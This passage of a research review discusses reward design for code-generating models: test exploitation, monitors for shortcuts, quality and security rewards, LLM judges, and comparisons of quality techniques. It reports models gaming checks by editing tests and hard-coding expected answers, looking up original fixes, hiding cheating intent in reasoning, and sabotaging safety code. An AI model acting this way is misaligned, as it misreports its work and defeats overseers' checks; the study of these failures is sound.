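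The habit carried over to ordinary programming exercises. On HumanEval, the researchers showed the models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. They used a language model to flag solutions with hard-coded answers, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share it flagged rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These models had learned to change files in the arithmetic game but copied expected values into their code on HumanEval, so they had apparently learned something more general than how to change files.

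The experiment is limited because the models are small, each problem takes a single turn, and the model can edit the test, which many training setups prevent. It shows how exploitation can start and spread, but the 96% figure is not an estimate for commercial coding agents.

### Shortcuts in repository tasks

*The Verification Horizon* gives figures on shortcuts from more realistic training. The Qwen Team trained an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on tasks from GitHub and rewarded it for passing each task's tests. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but the agent could still gain by looking for the original fix. It retrieved some form of the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that looked up a fix from outside the project passed 62%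 of the time. Attempts that exploited the environment itself, such as by changing the evaluation files, passed less often than average, presumably because the team had blocked the known exploits.

The team then added a monitor that recorded the agent's commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward when any of these matched a shortcut on a list. Another agent regularly reviewed new attempts and added any shortcuts it found to the list. The table compares training with and without the monitor. Its first two columns of figures add together the report's separate rates for clean passes and passes with a shortcut.

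| Benchmark | Passed, no monitor | Passed, monitor | Passed cleanly, no monitor | Passed cleanly, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the monitor passed without a shortcut almost twice as often as the model trained without it. The model trained without the monitor had an ordinary pass rate 12 points higher, but more than half of its passes involved a shortcut.

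The clean rates depend on the monitor, which the team also used to train the model. A pass that relies on a shortcut the monitor misses counts as clean, and training against the monitor may teach the model such shortcuts. But an agent that looked up a fix might have solved the task without it, so 36.5% probably understates how often the unmonitored model could solve tasks without shortcuts.

Khalifa and colleagues cite reports of similar behaviour in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI model learned to override its tests, and under further optimisation it continued to cheat while its written reasoning hid its intentions. This is a reason to monitor actions, as the Qwen Team did, as well as reasoning. At Anthropic, models that had learned to hack coding tasks later sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

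Teaching a model good principles beforehand may not be enough to prevent it from hacking tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow assigned rules or values, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They evaluated the models on new tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so any pass must be a hack. The earlier training did not prevent hacking.

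### Whether test rewards make code verbose

Exploiting a test is different from passing it legitimately with long or careless code. The evidence that test rewards cause verbose code is much weaker than the evidence that they cause exploitation. A pass/fail reward gives no credit for extra lines, so the verbosity would have to come from some other part of training.

Kadam describes two plausible mechanisms, though nobody had studied either directly on code quality. The first occurs in training on human preferences, where one study found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement. This suggests that the preference scores largely reflected length.

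The second is a bias in GRPO, which in its original form divides each attempt's influence by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The bias depends on the length of the whole response, most of which may be reasoning. Kadam knows of no direct measurement of whether longer reasoning leads to longer code.

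A third mechanism follows from the arithmetic of reinforcement learning, even with perfect tests. Suppose a model writes messy working code 30% of the time, clean working code 10% of the time and broken code the other 60%. Its average reward $J$ is 0.4. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, where each kind of output has its own adjustable score, one step changes the score of output $i$ in proportion to

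$$p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

where $p_i$ is its probability. That is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the messy code and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the clean code. After one step of size 1, their probabilities are about 38% and 11%. Both have risen, but the messy code was three times as common as the clean code and is now 3.4 times as common. The reward doesn't prefer messy code. It strengthens whichever kind of working code the model already writes most often, so a model with tidy habits would become tidier. Real networks adjust many outputs at once, so they may not behave this way.

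The Qwen Team found that rewards from LLM judges made code longer. In training on web pages, the judges looked at screenshots, in one version together with the source code. Models learned to write increasingly verbose CSS and JavaScript, the languages that control a page's appearance and behaviour, because this raised their scores. A judge that tested the running page gave better results without making the output longer. This is evidence against replacing tests with a judge's impression, but it is little evidence about the effects of test rewards.

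Comparisons between existing models don't support a simple link between coding ability and careless code either. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable code. But that finding rests partly on issues per thousand lines. This rate can fall when a model pads its code with harmless lines, so it is a poor measure of verbosity. Model developers may also already include code quality in their private rewards.

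A direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with a pass/fail reward and the other with the same reward plus a term for concise code. Researchers could then compare the copies and the original model on tasks that all three pass. Kadam's main experiments don't allow this comparison, because they used both tests and code analysers to train every fine-tuned model.

### Adding quality to the reward

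Suppose $t$ is 1 if a solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. Developers can use the quality score alone, add it to the test result, or count it only for passing solutions:

$$R_{alone} = q \qquad R_{added} = t + \lambda q \qquad R_{gated} = t\,(1 + \lambda q)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much quality matters. The table uses $\lambda = 0.5$ and invented quality scores.

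| Solution | $t$ | $q$ | Alone | Added | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and readable | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Correct but messy | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Readable, with one bug | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Empty file | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stores the tests' answers | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.48 | 1.48 |

An empty file has no style errors, complexity or vulnerabilities, so it gets a top score if the reward measures only quality. REAL is a training method that combines tests with analysers for security and maintainability. According to Kadam, its developers first tried a reward for quality alone, and the model learned to submit empty code or comments. In another study, effectively empty output got a perfect score on a standard maintainability index.

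Adding the test result puts every passing solution in the table ahead of every failing one. But if a task is so hard that no attempt passes, the attempts differ only in quality, and the empty file still beats a real attempt with one bug. Training would then teach the model not to attempt hard tasks.

A gate removes this incentive because every failing solution gets zero. Masud and colleagues generally recommend using test results as the main reward when developers can run the code, and judging other qualities only in correct solutions. They cite Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. But a gated reward gives the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails.

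### Security and speed as rewards

Training for security is difficult because the secure and insecure versions of a program may differ by only a few tokens, such as a call that cleans user input. If training treats every token equally, those few have little influence, so several methods that Kadam reviews concentrate training on the parts that differ.

Most of these methods seem to reduce correctness only slightly on their developers' own benchmarks, but stricter evaluations are less favourable. In one, static analysers overestimated security by a factor of 7 to 21, and 37 to 60% of the outputs they classified as secure didn't work. In another, which counted only solutions that were both safe and correct, earlier methods often made models 14 to 54% worse.

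Speed is also difficult to reward, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can turn tiny timing errors into large advantages. Suppose four correct solutions are equally fast, but their measured times are 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 seconds. If the reward falls steadily with runtime, their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The fastest and slowest measurements differ only because of noise, yet their advantages are further from average than those of the passing and failing attempts in the first example. One study that Kadam quotes found that small problems with noise, sparse rewards or unstable training could make reinforcement learning for speed fail.

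Developers can reduce the problem by treating nearly equal times as equal, or by counting instructions instead of measuring time. In one set of measurements that Kadam cites, runtime varied by 12% between runs and instruction counts by 0.03%. Kadam still concludes that training for efficiency tends to trade off against correctness.

### Rewards from rubrics and users

A rubric score is easy to use as a reward because it is already a number. Raghavendra and colleagues propose using their generated rubrics both to train models and to choose patches, but their main results are on choosing patches. A rubric that can pick a good patch from 16 candidates may not remain reliable over thousands of training steps, which can push a model towards patches that the rubric scores too highly.

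The Qwen Team's work on web pages tests rubrics more directly. Its rubrics averaged 26 criteria per task, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judges' rankings of eight models correlated well with human rankings (0.81 to 0.91), but the judges agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Random guessing would match people about a third of the time if a draw counts as a third possible answer.

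For training, agreement on individual comparisons matters more than agreement on how models rank. Errors in single comparisons can average out when eight models are ranked over 671 tasks, but GRPO compares only a few attempts at one task, so errors there directly affect what the model learns.

The team's better judge scores a page by using it. A model reads the task and plans actions, such as filling in a form and pressing a button. A browser carries them out, and the judge scores the results against the rubric. Extra code doesn't raise the score unless it improves the page. The team used this judge to choose the best of four outputs for each task, then trained a model on the chosen outputs. The model's score on the team's human-rated benchmark rose from 78 to 84. However, this compares the model with itself before the training. Training on randomly chosen outputs might also have raised the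 score, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge.

Learned reward models, which predict a score from examples, have similar problems. Kadam cites a study of a reward model that scored steps of code generation. When it couldn't run the code, it picked solutions no better than random scores did. But a newer model trained to recognise insecure steps helped choose secure programs. Both results come from using reward models to select programs, and a model being trained on a scorer's output has far more opportunity to find the scorer's mistakes.

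The Qwen Team didn't train a reward model on user feedback, because it expected the coding model to exploit one as it improved. Instead, the team used a language model to label users' replies as positive, negative or neutral, and trained the coding model directly on the labelled conversations. The users were senior engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. Only 3.5% of their later replies were positive, since satisfied users usually move on to the next request, and 20% were negative. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, one of them by 13.3 points. Users can object to things that no test checks, although most of the complaints were about code that didn't work or a misunderstood request.

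### What a correctness gate inherits from the tests

A gate blocks only the solutions that fail its tests. In the table of rewards, the solution that stores the tests' answers passes and gets the highest reward, because it is short and simple enough to score well on quality. A solution that computes the answers has to handle real inputs, which makes it more complex. Adding a quality term can therefore give a model more incentive to cheat than a plain pass/fail reward would.

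The quality term also can't correct for a test that is too strict, because the gate gives zero to any code that fails. The function named `dedupe` gets zero however good it is.

Developers increasingly use language models to find and repair such tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examines this process. One model writes a wrong patch that passes the tests, another writes a new test to catch it, and an LLM judge decides whether the new test catches it. The researchers checked these decisions by running each new test on the wrong patch and on the reference patch. The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it approved the new test and running the test could settle the question. It reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

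Running the test on both patches takes little effort and makes the judge unnecessary, but it only confirms that the new test catches one wrong patch. A model in training may find another that it misses. The Qwen Team regularly reviews new attempts, which addresses this problem better than a single audit before training.

### Quality techniques compared at equal compute

Researchers claim that many published techniques improve code quality, but these techniques often use several times as many model calls as the baseline. Kadam therefore compared them with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ solutions and a program discards those that fail the public tests, then keeps the one in which code analysers find the fewest problems.

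Kadam selected 66 techniques from the literature, including prompts, revision loops, groups of agents and training methods, and ran them on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 did better than a single attempt on every measure of the quality they targeted. Compared with best-of-$n$ at about four calls per task, only one technique did better on its main target by more than the 95% margin of error, while 22 did worse by more than that margin and 43 were within it.

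One success among 66 techniques is what chance would produce. Even if none had a real advantage, about 2.5% of them, or one to two, would exceed a 95% margin in the favourable direction.

The other techniques may still be useful. The typical margin for the main security measure was about six points, so the comparison could miss a gain of four. The comparison with four calls also doesn't account for an advantage of training methods, which is that most need only one call per task once training is over. When Kadam compared them with best-of-two, three of the ten did better on every target measure, but Kadam didn't test whether chance could explain this.

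When techniques beat sampling, it was mostly on the measure they had optimised. Kadam also trained two Gemma models with GRPO, rewarding solutions that passed their tests and had no analyser findings. The table compares them with the two untrained models. For each model, the same ranking method picked the best of four solutions.

| Measure | Gemma 4 31B | After training | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | After training |
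|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Solutions with a security issue | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Complexity per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| LLM judge's quality score (1–5) | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Solutions both working and secure | 55.4% | 56.2% | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| HumanEval+ problems solved | 94.0% | 88.3% | 86.4% | 92.9% |
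| New contest problems solved | 29.1% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 22.8% |

The first two rows count findings that overlap with the reward, and both counts fell clearly. The next three rows measure quality in other ways, and only one of their six results, the second model's judge score, rose by more than the margin of error. Human raters saw no clear difference. Correctness on HumanEval+ fell for one model and rose for the other, and on new contest problems it didn't clearly change for either. Many models may have seen HumanEval+ problems in training, so the contest results are probably the better guide.

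Other techniques followed the same pattern. Of 29 aimed at security, 23 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-$n$ did, but only six produced a higher share of code that both worked and was secure. All 22 techniques aimed at efficiency produced faster code than a single attempt did on one timed benchmark, but only nine did better on a measure based on instruction counts.

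Kadam's paper is a single-author preprint made with extensive help from language models, which screened the studies and extracted their results. In an audit, an independent coder disagreed with 20.9% of the extracted entries. These disagreements affect the review's counts of what earlier studies found more than they affect the new experiments. The main concern with the experiments is whether Kadam reimplemented the techniques faithfully. Of the 52 reimplementations that could be checked against a published number, 48 came within 5% of it. Kadam was one of the human raters, and the others were colleagues at the same company. The main LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested.

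### From a benchmark to a trained model

Benchmark designers often hope that better verifiers will lead to better models. This will happen only if developers change their training in response to the benchmark and the change improves the model's code in general.

The experiments above support part of the second step. Removing cheating examples, adding a monitor and rewarding code with fewer analyser findings all changed what models did. But reducing analyser findings did little to improve other measures of quality, so a model that scores better on a rubric after training on it may have learned only what the rubric measures.

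There is less evidence for the first step, because none of these experiments changed a benchmark and then observed how developers responded. Developers do borrow methods from benchmarks. The Qwen Team, for example, builds and checks its training tasks much as SWE-bench does. Developers might also borrow a good performance check or rubric if a benchmark included one.

Differences between current models suggest that models can improve at more than what ordinary tests measure. In Kadam's comparison, security clearly improved with general capability, although ordinary tests rarely check it. Efficiency hardly improved, which is consistent with models improving only at what those tests measure. Private rewards, better training data and general ability could all contribute to these differences.

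A new benchmark's effect would be easier to detect by comparing the quality it measures with qualities it doesn't. Suppose a popular benchmark starts to reject slow patches. If developers respond by training for speed, later models should improve more on unrelated speed benchmarks than in, say, documentation. This would still be indirect evidence, because developers might have started to care about speed for other reasons. A developer could test the check's effect directly by training two copies of a model, one with the check in its reward and one without, and having maintainers review patches from both without knowing which copy wrote them.
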